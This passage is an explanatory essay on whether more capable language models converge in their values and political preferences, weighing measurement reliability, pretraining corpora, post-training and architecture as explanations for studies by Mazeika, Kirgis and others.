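Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more similar utilities. When they measured the models' preferences among 150 American policy proposals, most of the models had similar political preferences. They suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes the convergence, but they did not test this by varying the data.

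Part of the convergence may come from more consistent answers. A weak model's choices contain a lot of chance variation, which hides any preferences it shares with other models. For correlations, the standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

Reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same model. Suppose the true correlation between two models' preferences is always 0.8. The observed correlation is 0.4 if both models have a reliability of 0.5, and 0.76 if both have a reliability of 0.95. As reliability rose, the models would seem to converge even though their underlying preferences were no more alike. Mazeika and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, because stronger models gave contradictory answers much less often.

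*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same alternative. It used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that each tenfold increase in weights brought a model's choices about 21% closer to people's. At that rate, halving the distance would take roughly a thousand times as many weights. Larger models could be approaching a common moral outlook or just answering more consistently.

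Kirgis found the opposite trend relative to people, with the more capable models in almost every developer's range further from the American average. The two studies used very different questions, so models could become more like people on one set and less like them on the other.

Kirgis's result is also compatible with convergence among models. As models improved, they generally put less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. If they all move away from the public's values in the same direction, they can become more alike. Kirgis does conclude that differences between models also grow with capability, but the evidence for this is less clear than for their growing distance from the public.

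Even if stronger models agree more, capability may not be the reason. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) reports that leading Chinese and Western models are similarly reluctant to abandon a moral choice when told it will have bad consequences, and attributes this to scale. But stronger models are usually also newer, so their developers have had more opportunity to copy one another's post-training methods and train on one another's output. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to compare models of different sizes trained on the same corpus with the same post-training.

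### What released models can't reveal

Web text and post-training are the best-supported explanations. Independent corpora have similar political profiles, and the OLMo 3 base model already leans the same way as its post-trained versions. Post-training data is even more one-sided, and post-training can make models from different countries diverge. Training on other models' output is a plausible part of post-training's effect, because developers often use that output as example answers, and Bhatia and colleagues found that it can shift opinions. However, training on model output can't explain why older corpora lean as they do.

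The influence of architecture is much harder to judge, because nearly all the models in these surveys are transformers. A shared design can't explain their differences. Qwen and Llama can disagree about China although both are transformers, so the architecture doesn't determine a model's view of China. But it could still contribute to the values the models have in common.

Almost every released model belongs in one cell of the invented table of two architectures and two corpora, a transformer trained on recent text. Changing either the text or the architecture might remove their shared lean completely or barely affect it. Testing another hundred transformers trained on the web would make the estimate for that cell more precise but reveal nothing about the other three.

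Post-training is easier to isolate because some developers release both a base model and its post-trained version, which share an architecture and a corpus. Researchers can only isolate the effect of the corpus with a transformer trained largely on text from outside the web, such as talkie. For architecture, they need models with different architectures but closely matched training, such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid.
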